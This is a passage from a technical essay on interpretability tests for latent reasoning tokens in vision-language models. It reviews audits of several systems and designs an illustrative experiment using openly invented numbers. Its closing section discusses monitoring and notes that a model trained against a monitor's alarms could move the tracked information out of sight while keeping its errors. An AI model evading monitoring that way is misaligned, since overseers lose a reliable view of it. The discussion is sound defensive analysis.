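The second audit, *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, examined why models ignore their tokens. It tested LanteRn, LVR, Monet and ILVR by replacing their tokens in four ways. The most realistic replacement uses tokens computed from a crop of an unrelated image, which look normal but have nothing to do with the question. The scores below are from V*. The versions of LanteRn and Monet without reinforcement learning gave similar results.

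| Latent tokens (V*, %) | ILVR | LVR | LanteRn | Monet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 63 | 80 | 72 | 82 |
| From an unrelated image | 61 | 81 | 71 | 79 |
| Noise | 60 | 81 | 70 | 80 |
| Zeros | 65 | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| None | 46 | 81 | 71 | 78 |

For every model, at least one uninformative replacement kept accuracy within two points. The researchers tested six trained models on three benchmarks, and no model's own tokens did significantly better than all four replacements in any of the 18 cases. That standard is hard to meet on a benchmark of 191 questions, where an effect of a few points could easily go undetected. The results on 3,000 questions from VisCoT, a dataset with annotated crops, are more convincing. ILVR, for example, did 1.3 points better there with tokens from an unrelated image than with its own.

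Poor tokens can't be the whole explanation, because supplying the correct ones hardly helped. On VisCoT, tokens computed from the true crop raised LVR's accuracy from 73% to 77%, but removing the tokens raised it to 78%. LanteRn scored 83% with either its own tokens or the correct ones.

The researchers suspected the training data. A crop contains nothing that isn't already in the full image, and compressing it into a few vectors loses some detail. To test this, they retrained LanteRn on three kinds of data. The first was ordinary images. The second blacked out the relevant region of the input image but still computed the target tokens from the original crop, so only the tokens held the evidence. The third was puzzles with Tetris-like shapes, in which the model must work out how shape A was rotated to give shape B, then choose which of four pictures shows shape C rotated in the same way.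 Chance accuracy on the puzzles is 25%.

| Tokens at test time (accuracy, %) | Ordinary images | Masked images | Rotation puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tokens from the helper image | 79 | 75 | 86 |
| The model's own | – | – | 33 |
| From another image | 78 | 61 | 30 |
| Noise | 79 | 59 | 26 |
| Zeros | 80 | 59 | 25 |
| Separate model trained with pause tokens | 79 | 59 | 34 |

With ordinary images, a model trained with uninformative pause tokens did as well as one that received the correct visual tokens. When the image no longer contained the evidence, wrong tokens lowered scores by 14 to 16 points. The same architecture can therefore learn to use the contents of its tokens, but whether it does depends on what other information is available.

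The rotation puzzles reveal a separate problem, which is that a model may not learn to generate useful tokens even when training gives it a reason to use them. The model scored 86% with the correct tokens but only 33% with its own, no better than with pause tokens. In the published example, the helper image is shape C at the correct angle, so the correct tokens nearly reveal the answer, and reading them is much easier than producing them. The model's own tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 across different puzzles, so they could carry little information about any particular one.

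### Slots, markers and format

*Beyond Visual Memory*, the third audit, separates three parts of a latent block: the slots, which are the latent tokens themselves; the markers, which open and close the block; and the format, which is the block's presence, position and length. It tests versions of MVH, ILVR and Monet. Replacing the slots' contents had little effect, which left open whether the markers or the format produced the benefit.

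The researchers collected the questions that a model answered correctly with its latent block but incorrectly when the program banned the block. They then retested the model on these questions, keeping the block's two markers but leaving nothing between them. MVH and ILVR still answered between 78% and 100% of the questions correctly on every benchmark. Monet was the exception, with 45% to 90% correct after supervised training. Its reinforcement-trained version got 0% to 62% correct, though two of those percentages are based on only two questions each.

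These percentages leave out questions that the model gets right only without the block. The paper's other measurements imply that banning the block lowers average accuracy by about 13 points for ILVR's first stage and 9 points for the supervised version of MVH, but doesn't lower it for the reinforcement-trained version of MVH. In that last case, the markers preserve correct answers to particular questions, even though the block doesn't improve average accuracy.

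Markers seem mainly to switch the model between modes. Setting their embeddings to zero lowered accuracy by 58.5 points in supervised MVH and 65.1 points in ILVR's first stage. Nearly all of these models' runs on V* then opened one latent block after another without finishing, so the drop reflects lost control over the output more than lost visual evidence. In Monet and ILVR's second stage, zeroing the markers lowered accuracy by at most two points, although these systems are about as accurate as the others.

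The researchers built MVH to give the visual-evidence claim its best chance, and they assigned its slots two roles. Ten of its 20 training targets summarise the whole image and nine regions of it, and the other ten represent details relevant to the question. The slots came to differ as intended, with the detail slots changing more than the summary slots when the question changed but the image stayed the same. Yet replacing the slots' contents lowered performance by only 1.3 points in the supervised version and 1.2 in the other version.

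That test may have missed the detail slots, because the main experiments used eight slots and training put the ten summary targets first. A separate run of the supervised version used all 20 slots and scored 67.7%, compared with 67.8% for eight. The detail slots did not measurably improve the score, even though they had learned something different from the summary slots.

Two further experiments used real hidden states instead of artificial vectors. In one, the researchers took slot states from a run with the image and inserted them into a run without it. Accuracy rose from 22.8% to 27.6%, far below the 84.5% reached with the image. With only 58 examples, the gain could be due to chance.

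The other experiment patched slot states from one question's run into another's at an early, middle or late layer. The model gave the donor question's answer in 5.3% to 12.7% of cases. The paper compares this with a chance rate of 25%, but a model that ignored the patch and answered 80% of questions correctly would pick any particular wrong option about 7% of the time, so the result is close to what we would expect without transfer. It doesn't entirely rule out transfer, because patching one layer leaves the slots' original states available at earlier layers, and later layers can still read the image.

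### Helping without being read

Models often do worse without their latent tokens even when their answers don't depend on the information in those tokens. In ILVR's results on V*, for example, removing the latent tokens lowered the score by 17 points, while replacing them with zeros didn't lower it.

*CALR* (2026) reports a more extreme case in Render-of-Thought, a system that trains latent tokens on images of written reasoning. Removing or randomising the tokens lowered accuracy from 43% to 1%, but replacing them with tokens from another problem, or with a constant, left it at 42% or 43%. The model fails without these tokens, but they don't have to come from the problem it is solving. A removal test alone would have suggested that they were essential to its reasoning.

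Tokens can help in this way by adding positions for computation and perhaps by changing how the model attends to the image. In *Beyond Visual Memory*, models in the MVH and ILVR systems attended to a smaller part of the image at latent positions than when they wrote the answer. The researchers banned the latent block and imposed the narrower pattern on the answer positions, which recovered 36% to 47% of the questions that the models lost without the block. Equally narrow attention to random places recovered 33% to 42%. Much of the effect may therefore come from narrowing attention to any part of the image, since the places that the model chose showed no reliable advantage over random ones.

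None of the three audits tested Chain-of-Visual-Thought, VisMem, MemGen, DreamVLA or the specialised tokens of Sun and colleagues, though Luo and colleagues included Chain-of-Visual-Thought in their comparison with written reasoning. *Beyond Visual Memory* also excludes designs that restrict access to the image, and notes that video, robots and long-term planning might give latent tokens other uses. Apart from MVH, the audited systems don't divide their tokens by function, so the results are more informative about visual evidence in general than about specialisation.

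### Making the tokens the only route

Before any of these audits, *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2025) addressed the problem by changing the attention mask. Its method, LIVR, adds 16 latent tokens after the question, each with its own learned embedding. LIVR needs no helper images and applies a loss only to the answer.

In the first stage of training, the answer can attend to the question and the latent tokens but not to the image. The question can't attend to the image either, because it could otherwise pass visual information to the answer. The latent tokens can attend to both the question and the image. Any visual information that improves the answer has to go through them, so the loss on the answer trains them to carry it. The second stage restores normal attention, and the model learns to combine the latent tokens with the image.

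The control model has the same 16 tokens but skips the first stage. Both models started from Qwen3-VL-4B and learned to judge which of two boxes better fits an object. A test set of 122 questions gave these results.

| Test condition (accuracy, %) | Control | LIVR |
|---|---|---|
| Normal attention | 79.51 | 83.61 |
| Latent tokens removed | 79.51 | 76.23 |
| Image available only through latent tokens | 43.44 | 70.49 |

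The control model scores the same with or without its tokens, and the same as a model given ordinary fine-tuning without tokens. When the tokens are its only access to the image, it does no better than guessing. LIVR still answers 70.49% correctly then, so its tokens hold a good deal of useful visual information even after the second stage. With neither the tokens nor direct access to the image, LIVR also falls to 43.44%.

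The test set is small, so the 4.1-point advantage over the control is five questions, and removing LIVR's tokens reduces the number of correct answers by nine. When the image is available only through the tokens, the difference is 33 questions, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The accuracy advantage is also more credible across tasks than on this one. Over nine visual tasks, LIVR beat ordinary fine-tuning by an average of 3.43 points with this model, and by 6.24 and 5.60 points with two others.

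Neither test settles whether LIVR uses the contents of its tokens under normal attention. Removing tokens can hurt performance for reasons unrelated to their contents, as Render-of-Thought shows. The restricted-attention test shows that the model can use the contents when it has no alternative. Replacing the tokens' hidden states with those from another image, under normal attention, would test whether the model uses the contents when it has other options.

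Li, Shang and colleagues tested whether the method needs both the latent tokens and the restricted mask. With the mask but no latent tokens, so that visual information had to pass through the question, the model scored 80.33%. With the tokens but only the direct route from image to answer blocked, it scored 77.87%, probably because information could still reach the answer through the question. One remaining route around the latent tokens seems to be enough to weaken the training.

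They also compared separate embeddings with one embedding repeated 16 times. Separate embeddings scored higher on all three tasks (83.61% against 81.15%, 64.75% against 61.87%, and 67.81% against 63.70%). The differences are only three, four and six questions. These results suggest a modest benefit from distinct vectors, but they don't show that separate functions are responsible, since no token has an assigned function.

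### Forcing a route is not enough

Luo and colleagues add a loss with a similar purpose to LIVR's mask. Their method, AnchorSim, makes one prediction with the latent tokens and another with visual information hidden, and training pushes the two apart. Another term keeps the full prediction close to that of a slowly updated teacher that also has the correct answer. The model improved on its starting point by an average of 13.5 points over nine benchmarks, and disturbing its latent tokens now had a clear effect. The loss is less strict than a mask because, according to the paper, the second prediction is made with the image masked as well as the tokens, so a model could satisfy part of the loss by relying more on the image.

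Most of these experiments replace the whole latent block. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) instead replaces only the tokens that the answer attends to most and leaves the others unchanged. It reports that its own system, ReaLVR, depends more on those tokens. This test comes closer to measuring what individual tokens contribute, but it doesn't identify their functions.

Blocking the answer's other access to visual information works only if the latent tokens can carry that information. Park, Jung and Kang (2026), in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, retrained six existing systems, including LVR and Monet, so that the answer could get visual information only through the latent tokens. None scored above 39.8% on V*, where the original model without latent tokens scores 79.6%. The paper's own system, CVRR, scored 81.2% under the same restriction.

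CVRR adds no new tokens. The image and question pass through the model's first 21 layers as usual, after which the question's hidden states contain most of the relevant visual information. CVRR then updates those states several times while rereading the image features, and discards the image before answering. Versions trained without the rereading scored 69.1%, so the repeated updates contribute.

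Park and colleagues also swapped the final states between pairs of images with the same question but different answers. Accuracy fell from 73.3% to 26.7%, below the 50.0% it reached when the states contained no visual information. This follows from CVRR's design. The question is the same and the states are the only source of visual information, so swapping them reproduces the other image's run. The more informative result is that the model still performs well with every other route for visual information closed, which the six older systems could not do even after retraining.

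## How to test which tokens do what

Most of the experiments so far replaced a whole block of latent tokens or compared models that differed in several ways. Finding out what a single token does takes a more controlled experiment. Repetition is a good task for this because the model is small, the correct response is always known, and the only hard part is stopping at the right count. For this task, Sun and colleagues trained one vector for the start of the query and another for every comma, and suggested that one token memorises the instruction while others track progress. The experiment below tests whether two vectors do better than one because the functions conflict when they share a vector, and what each vector contributes to the trained model. Its results are invented to show how the calculations work.

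### Four ways to assign the vectors

Training can follow Sun and colleagues' recipe of ten passes through the examples in batches of 16, which makes 2,560 updates. Four versions of the model differ only in their latent tokens.

| Version | Vectors trained | Tokens at each place | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1 | 1 | The same vector everywhere |
| By place | 2 | 1 | One vector at the start, the other before every comma |
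| Random | 2 | 1 | One vector at a random place in each text, the other everywhere else |
| Paired | 2 | 2 | Both vectors at every place |

The random version uses one of its vectors only once per text, because the by-place version uses the start vector only once. It has to pick a new random place for that vector in each text. If the third comma always had a different vector from the fourth, the model could use the pattern to count.

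The random version has as many parameters as the by-place version, but training may be unable to use them. At the shared vector's best value, the gradients from all the places sum to zero on average. The gradient from a randomly chosen place is then also zero on average, so both random vectors can settle at the shared value. The paired version has extra parameters that training can use, but it needs twice as many tokens. An exact match is impossible because the model accepts only vectors of 2,048 numbers, so a single vector can't have as many parameters as two.

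If the by-place version beats all the others, dividing the vectors by place must help in some way. If it beats the shared version but not the paired one, the extra parameters could explain its advantage.

The test prompts should ask for totals from 11 to 15, which never occur in training, and every version should get the same prompts. With 1,024 prompts, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of about 1.5 points from the choice of prompts alone. Differences between training runs add to this error, and the three seeds Sun and colleagues used are too few to estimate those differences well. Training one or two vectors takes little enough compute that using 20 seeds is practical.

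### Measuring the conflict between places

The by-place version could clearly outperform the shared one for reasons other than conflicting gradients, so testing for conflict requires measuring the gradients while the shared version trains. The program gives each place its own copy of the vector, with identical values, and runs backpropagation once. This produces a gradient g_S for the start and a gradient g_C summed over all the commas, both from the same examples. The cosine between g_S and g_C shows whether they conflict.

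Real gradients tend to occupy far fewer than 2,048 dimensions, so their cosines are likely to be larger by chance than those of two random directions in the full space, which are about 0.02 in size. Compared with 0.02, even a small negative cosine might look significant. A better baseline is the cosine between the gradient at one of the same places, picked at random, and the gradient at the rest.

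The timing of the measurement matters because the gradients cancel once the shared vector has converged, so the cosine is then −1 for any division with nonzero gradients. Suppose the gradients at convergence, reduced to two numbers each, are as follows.

| Division (invented values) | One group | Other group | Cosine | Length of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By place | (0.3, −0.4) | (−0.3, 0.4) | −1 | 0.5 |
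| Random | (0.03, −0.04) | (−0.03, 0.04) | −1 | 0.05 |

The cosines are identical, but the start and the commas oppose each other ten times as strongly as two arbitrary groups do. The cosine is therefore useful during training and the lengths at the end.

A further step turns this measurement into an experiment. Take the converged shared vector, split it into a start copy and a comma copy, and continue training. With a small step size η, the training loss should fall by about

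η (‖g_S‖² + ‖g_C‖²)

on the next update. This is 0.5η for the division by place and 0.005η for the random one, while a single vector would gain nothing. The training loss falls under any division, so the deciding comparison is accuracy on new prompts. If conflict between the start and the commas had limited the shared vector, splitting it by place should raise that accuracy and splitting it at random should not. This is stronger evidence than the cosine, which Jiang and colleagues found to be a poor predictor of how well two tasks combine.

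A positive result would not identify the functions, because the two places could need different vectors for reasons unrelated to remembering an instruction or tracking progress. The next tests therefore examine how the by-place model uses each vector.

### Scoring stopping and copying separately

Sun and colleagues report a single accuracy score, in which an answer is correct only if it has both the right equation and the right number of copies. The experiment needs a separate score for each to show whether a vector affects one ability more than the other.

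Both scores are easier to interpret if the program feeds the model the correct response and records its prediction at each position. If the model wrote freely, one early mistake would change everything after it. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* to find which steps of a written argument depend on which earlier ones. They delete a step, keep the rest of the text fixed, and measure how the average log-probability of each later step changes.

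For copying, the score can be the share of the equation's tokens that the model ranks first, with the average log-probability as a finer measure. For stopping, the important positions are the commas in the response, where the model either ends or begins another copy. After the kth further copy, let

D_k = logit(end of text) − logit(first token of another copy)

A logit is the score the model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. D_k should be negative until the last copy is complete and positive after it. A prompt counts as a correct stop only if every D_k has the right sign.

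### Ablation and the double dissociation

Let H_stop(C) be the number of points by which ablating the comma vector lowers the stopping score, and H_copy(C) the number by which it lowers the copying score. H_stop(S) and H_copy(S) are the same quantities for the start vector. Suppose that the comma vector is mainly for stopping and the start vector mainly for copying. A double dissociation then requires two positive differences:

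Δ_C = H_stop(C) − H_copy(C) > 0

Δ_S = H_copy(S) − H_stop(S) > 0

| Invented scores (%) | Stopping | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 80 | 98 |
| Comma vector ablated | 30 | 90 |
| Start vector ablated | 70 | 60 |

Ablating the comma vector lowers the stopping score by 50 points and the copying score by 8, so Δ_C is 42. Ablating the start vector lowers the stopping score by 10 points and the copying score by 38, so Δ_S is 28.

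Their sum, 70, is the overall contrast. A positive sum alone does not show that the two vectors have different functions. If ablating the start vector had left stopping at 40% and copying at 88%, Δ_S would be −30 and the sum would still be +12, even though both vectors would matter mainly for stopping.

A ten-point drop in stopping may not be equivalent to a ten-point drop in copying, since one task is much harder, so it also helps to compare the two vectors within each function. In the table, stopping falls more without the comma vector (50 points against 10) and copying falls more without the start vector (38 against 8). Changing the scale could not reverse either result. Comparing within each function also guards against a difference in the amount removed, which was a problem with MemGen's clusters. The comma vector appears many times in a text and the start vector only once, but removing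 more would normally do more harm to both functions.

Real results are often less clear-cut. *MoETok* (Guo, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that compress an image into 256 tokens, and divided the tokens into two groups by their attention. "Content" tokens follow the objects in an image, and "Detail" tokens attend to fixed regions. The table gives the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on each group, and the error when a decoder rebuilds the image from that group.

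| Model | Tokens kept | Classification (%) | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | All 256 | 69.80 | 1.52 |
| Standard | 2 Content | 66.97 | Failed |
| Standard | 254 Detail | 67.66 | 1.56 |
| MoETok | All 256 | 74.05 | 1.37 |
| MoETok | 20 Content | 76.01 | Failed |
| MoETok | 236 Detail | 70.35 | 2.08 |

In the standard model, the dissociation is one-sided because reconstruction depends on the Detail tokens, but classification works about equally well from either group. In MoETok, it is two-sided. Dropping the Content tokens lowers classification accuracy by 3.7 points, and dropping the Detail tokens raises it. Yet the Detail tokens alone still support 70% accuracy, so the name "Content" is misleading if it implies that only those 20 tokens carry content. Each group also had a new classifier, so the results measure what information is available, not what an existing model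 uses.

### What to put in a token's place

Ablating a token means replacing its value, and a bad replacement can cause effects unrelated to the token's function. Zeros and strong noise may put the model in a state that never arises in normal use. In the visual audits, for example, zeros made one model repeat itself.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two ways of disrupting factual prompts. They either added noise to the subject's embedding or replaced the subject with a similar one, such as replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. They then restored parts of the model's original state to see which recovered the answer. In GPT-2 XL, the strongest effect was two to five times as large with noise as with a replacement. In a smaller model, noise made an attention head that normally helps with a task seem harmful. Zhang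 and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the model's usual mechanisms, and they recommend natural replacements.

The comma tokens' hidden states vary between prompts, so the program can use states from other prompts as natural replacements. This doesn't work for the start token, whose state is the same in every prompt. A reasonable alternative is a start vector trained for another task, such as splitting sentences. It should resemble other trained vectors without containing anything specific to Repetition.

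### When other parts compensate

A small effect from ablation doesn't prove that a component is unimportant, because other components can compensate for its absence. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled one layer at a time in a seven-billion-parameter model as it completed factual sentences, such as which sport a named player plays. When they disabled an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer than before. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally reduce the score of the most likely word, reduced it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together offset about 70% of the effect of the ablation.

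Suppose a layer adds 10 to the correct answer's logit, and later layers restore 7 when it is disabled. The experimenter then sees a drop of only 3. McGrath and colleagues call the 10 the direct effect and the 3 the total effect. A latent token can't have a direct effect on a later position, because everything it contributes passes through attention first, so its influence always passes through components that might compensate.

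One remedy is to ablate the token while keeping the original states at all other positions, except at the comma where the model either stops or continues. This prevents other latent tokens from taking over its function, though the layers at that comma can still respond.

Another is to ablate both vectors together. If stopping falls from 80% to 78% without the start vector, to 77% without the comma vector and to 20% without either, the harms are 2, 3 and 60 points. The excess over the sum of the single harms is

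60 − 2 − 3 = 55

so either vector can largely replace the other. Two single ablations would have suggested that neither mattered. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, cite similar warnings from neuroscience, where conclusions from single injuries can be wrong even when they form a double dissociation.

The same test is needed among the comma tokens, because neighbouring ones probably contain much of the same information. Wei and colleagues delete steps one at a time by default, and a version of their method that takes more compute also deletes random pairs. But their model of the results adds up a separate effect for each step, so it has no term for two steps that can replace each other. For the comma tokens, the program should compare the harm from intervening on each pair with the sum of the harms from intervening on each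 token alone.

### Swapping the vectors

Removing a comma token removes both its vector and a position where the model could compute something. Swapping the vectors keeps every position. Two vectors and two kinds of position give four combinations.

| Vector at the start | Vector at the commas | Stopping (%), invented |
|---|---|---|
| Start vector | Comma vector | 80 |
| Comma vector | Comma vector | 76 |
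| Start vector | Start vector | 35 |
| Comma vector | Start vector | 33 |

Changing the vector at the commas reduces stopping by 45 or 43 points, depending on which vector is at the start, while changing the vector at the start reduces it by only 4 or 2. Stopping in this example therefore depends on having the right vector at the commas, and hardly at all on which vector is at the start.

If stopping falls to 20% when the comma positions have no latent tokens, the full benefit of those tokens divides into two parts:

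80 − 20 = (80 − 35) + (35 − 20)

The 45 points come from having the comma vector at the commas instead of the start vector. The remaining 15 come from having any trained vector there, which includes the benefit of the extra positions. This division is approximate because the start vector may hurt performance at the commas. If it does, the second part is too small and can even be negative.

The random version from the start of the experiment is a useful check on the swap. Its vectors have no consistent places, so swapping them should make little difference. If the swap does as much damage there as in the by-place version, the damage isn't evidence of separate functions.

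### Moving the stopping point

Ablations and swaps can show that stopping depends on the comma tokens, but not what information those tokens contain. Activation patching can test whether their hidden states contain the requested total.

The test uses two prompts that differ only in how many times the model must write an equation, 6 in one and 8 in the other. Both prompts already include two copies, so the correct responses have four and six more. The program runs both prompts with four copies in the response, so the texts match position by position. At a chosen layer, it copies the hidden states of the latent tokens before the commas from the 6-times run into the 8-times run. If the model uses those states to determine when to stop, it should now stop the 8-times response after the fourth copy.

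The logit difference after the fourth copy, D₄, measures how far the model moves towards stopping. Following Zhang and Nanda, the effect can be scaled by the difference between the two unpatched runs:

E = (D_patched − D_8) / (D_6 − D_8)

If D₄ is −4 in the 8-times run, +5 in the 6-times run and +0.5 after patching, then E = 4.5/9 = 0.5. The patch has moved D₄ halfway to its value in the 6-times run, which is just enough to make the model stop. Probabilities would be a less sensitive measure. If the model considers only those two continuations, a change in D₄ from −8 to −4 raises the probability of stopping from 0.03% to 1.8%, an increase that would be easy to dismiss.

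Several variations are needed to interpret the result:

- Copying states from a different equation with the same total of 8 should leave the stopping point where it was. If it moves, the act of patching is disturbing the model.
- Donor prompts that ask for 5 or 7 copies should move the stopping point to three or five further copies. A patch that merely damages the model wouldn't produce such a regular pattern.
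- Patching only the tokens before the first two commas of the response tests whether they contain a number. The token before the last comma in the 6-times run might contain just a signal to stop now, whereas at the earlier commas neither run is about to stop.
- Copying the states of the number and the rest of the instruction gives the largest effect that one can expect. If this gives an E of 0.95 and the latent tokens give 0.05, the model takes the count almost entirely from the instruction.

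The test also needs to distinguish the total number of copies from the number still to write, since each determines the other when both prompts start with two copies. A prompt that asks for eight copies and already includes four leaves four to write, as does a prompt that asks for six and includes two. If the comma tokens store the number remaining, swapping their states between these two prompts at the same point in the response should change nothing. If they store the total, the model should stop at a different point.

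*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how searching the hidden state for the direction that encodes the total, then patching only that direction, can mislead. Suppose a state has three numbers, (h₁, h₂, h₃), and the model stops after 2h₂ + h₃ copies. In normal runs, h₁ and h₃ both equal the total and h₂ is 0, so h₃ alone determines the number of copies. The state is (8, 0, 8) in one run and (6, 0, 6) in another. A search might select the direction (1, 1, 0), in which h₁ and h₂ change together. Patching the first run to match the second along this direction lowers h₁ + h₂ from 8 to 6, which gives (7, −1, 8). The model then stops after 2 × (−1) + 8 = 6 copies, even though h₃ is unchanged.

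The patch appears to succeed perfectly only because it gives h₂ a value that it never has in normal use. The model doesn't read h₁ at all. Copying the whole state avoids this problem, because h₂ would remain 0 and any effect would have to come from h₃. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes a case in a real model where patching a learned direction reduced a logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the entire component changed it slightly in the opposite direction. Such effects are weak evidence about how the unaltered model works, though some researchers reply that the effects can still be meaningful.

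### What attention maps and probes leave out

Sun and colleagues supported their account of Repetition with an attention map. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026), a study of inserted tokens, compares such maps directly with interventions. It examines Laya, a model that chooses among answer options. Each option has a name and a description, and the model computes the option's score at a marker token in front of it. When the researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, a fine-tuned version of Laya followed the name in 67% of test questions. Blocking attention from each marker to its option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28 reduced this to 16%, while accuracy with the original names stayed at 90%.

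They then checked whether attention weights would have led them to the same conclusions. Across layers, the amount of attention to the names agreed fairly well with the effect of blocking it (rank correlation 0.73). Across individual heads, the correlation was 0.01, so a map of one head, or of a few heads chosen because they look interesting, would not have shown which heads mattered.

Blocking attention is also a useful test for Repetition. If the comma tokens collect the total from the instruction, blocking their attention to the total should disrupt stopping but not copying. If ordinary tokens collect it, the same block should have little effect.

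Probes have a different weakness, which is that they can find information in a token even if the model doesn't use it there. In Laya, a probe could recover an option's name from its marker at the first layer, long before the layers in which the name affected the choice. Finding the requested total in a comma token would similarly show only that the total was available there. Khan and colleagues also tried to erase the direction that one probe used, and this changed nothing. But the edit was weaker than a random one, so the result doesn't show that the model doesn't use the information.

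A powerful probe may do the task itself. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, an earlier version of their work, Béna and Goodman (2021) tested whether part of a network had learned to recognise a digit. When they retrained the layer that reads its output, accuracy was excellent even if the rest of the network had random, untrained weights. They had to put a bottleneck of five neurons in between to get a meaningful score. For Repetition, the equivalent control is a comma token with an untrained vector. The frozen model's attention may bring the total to that position anyway, so only a better result with the trained vector would be evidence of what training added.

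### Separate parts don't guarantee separate functions

Research on modular networks, which have distinct parts by design, gives some idea of what to expect. Béna and Goodman built about the simplest case possible. Two small networks each receive an image of a digit, and together they must output one of the two digits. Which one depends on whether the digits have the same parity. Each network can identify its own digit and needs to send the other only one bit of information, whether that digit is odd.

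Even so, the networks specialised only when very few connections linked them. In the 2021 experiments, each network had 100 neurons, which allows 10,000 connections in each direction. On two of three measures, specialisation began to rise only when fewer than about 100 of these were present. In the 2025 experiments, specialisation also depended on limited resources and on digits that varied independently. When both networks received both images, they specialised mainly if each was too small to identify both digits.

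Sun's latent tokens are much less separate than these networks. The same weights process the start token and the comma tokens, and the comma tokens can attend to the start token and to one another in every layer. If a single vector of 2,048 numbers is enough for both stopping and copying, training is unlikely to split these functions between tokens.

*Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) reached a similar conclusion from about 20,000 small models. Each example came with a label for the rule that determined the answer, such as which weighted sum of two numbers to compute. Modular models had one module per rule and learned which to use. As a benchmark for perfect specialisation, some models were given the correct module for each example, and these usually performed best. Models that learned which module to use did only slightly better than models without modules,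 and their specialisation got worse as the number of rules rose from 2 to 32. With only a few rules, even perfect specialisation helped little, which suggests any benefit in Repetition may be small. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) likewise reports that forcing weights into separate clusters hurt accuracy without giving the clusters meaningful roles. Making groups of neurons compete for inputs did lead the groups to specialise.

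These studies also provide ways to express specialisation as a number. For each part, Béna and Goodman take its score on its own task, subtract its score on the other task, and divide by the sum. Applied to the invented ablation results, the comma vector's specialisation for stopping is

(50 − 8) / (50 + 8) = 0.72

and the start vector's specialisation for copying is (38 − 10)/(38 + 10) = 0.58. The measure runs from −1 to 1, but it ignores the size of the effects. Harms of 0.5 and 0.08 points would also give 0.72, although both could easily be noise. As Béna and Goodman point out, a part that does both tasks perfectly and a part that does both badly each score zero. The original harms should always appear beside the ratio.

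Mittal and colleagues separately measure collapse, in which some modules go unused while others cover several rules. One of their measures is 1 − R·p_min, where R is the number of modules and p_min is the least-used module's share of use. Latent tokens have no share of use, but each token's share of the total harm from ablation can be used instead. In the invented results, the start vector accounts for 48 of the 106 points of harm, so the measure is 0.09. If ablating it did only one point of harm in total, the measure would be 0.97, and the model would in effect have one useful vector.

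A further control, based on their perfectly specialised models, is to build a version of Repetition in which the comma tokens' role is known. An attention mask could prevent every ordinary token after the requested number from attending to it, so that information about the number could reach them only through the latent tokens before the commas. The model's weights may have to be trained for this to work. If the masked model learns to stop at totals it hasn't encountered, the comma tokens must carry the total, and patching them should move the stopping point almost completely. If a test doesn't detect the comma tokens' role in this model, it can't be trusted to detect it in the original one.

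A token's role may change during a single response. When Béna and Goodman measured specialisation at each time step, it fell as soon as the two networks exchanged much information. The comma tokens should therefore get separate scores for each layer and each copy. They might remind the model of the task at first and act as a counter only near the end.

### Where a verified role holds

Even if all these tests show that the comma tokens carry the requested total, the result applies only to one trained model and one kind of prompt. The instruction could write "six" instead of 6, ask for sentences instead of equations, or separate the copies with semicolons, in which case the program would insert no comma tokens. Each change needs its own patching test, because the model could stop correctly in every case while obtaining the total in different ways.

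Choosing the layer with the largest effect and then reporting its effect on the same prompts exaggerates that effect. Khan and colleagues avoided this by selecting layers on two sets of options and testing them on two others, where blocking the names still reduced how often the model followed them from 75% to 19%. They also wrote down numerical predictions beforehand. Of the twelve they could score, nine were wrong, including the prediction that the names would matter in the first third of the network. Since people who know the model well were wrong so often, an explanation devised after seeing the results deserves little confidence until it passes a new test.

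Further training can change a token's role while barely changing the model's performance. In *Beyond Visual Memory*, ILVR depended heavily on its boundary markers after its first training stage but hardly at all after its second. Its average accuracy on four benchmarks was 66.6% after the first stage and 67.0% after the second, so the change was not visible in its ordinary scores.

Behaviour can also change while the mechanism remains. Khan and colleagues trained another version of Laya on examples with altered names, and it followed misleading names in only 11% of questions. The connection from the names to the markers still worked, but the descriptions outweighed the names. When they blocked the markers' attention to the descriptions, this version and a similar one followed the names in 56% to 58% of questions.

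With Sun's method, the vectors and weights are both fixed once training ends, so a verified role should persist as long as nobody updates the model. Fine-tuning the weights later could change how the model uses the same vectors, so researchers would then have to repeat the tests, starting with patching, the most specific one.

### Whether a monitor could rely on it

Someone monitoring the model might want to read the total from the comma tokens and raise an alarm if the model is about to write too many copies. They would need evidence that the model can't use any other source to decide when to stop, not just that these tokens can affect the decision. If patching the tokens moves the stopping point in 70% of prompts, the model may be using another source in the other 30%, and the monitor would miss errors that arise there. The masked version rules out other sources by design, unlike the original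 version.

A monitor can also raise false alarms. In the retrained version of Laya, one that tracked the connection from names to markers would detect activity on many questions where the descriptions decided the answer. When errors are rare, even an accurate monitor's alarms can be mostly false. If 1% of responses have too many copies, and the monitor flags 90% of those responses and 5% of the rest, only about 15% of its alarms are correct.

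Using the monitor could also undermine it. If developers train the model to avoid alarms, the easiest way for it to do so may be to move the total out of the comma tokens while still making the same stopping errors. McGrath and colleagues observed that other parts of a model can take over a function even without being trained to. Monitoring would therefore be safest if developers kept the alarm out of training and repeated the patching test on fresh prompts after every update.
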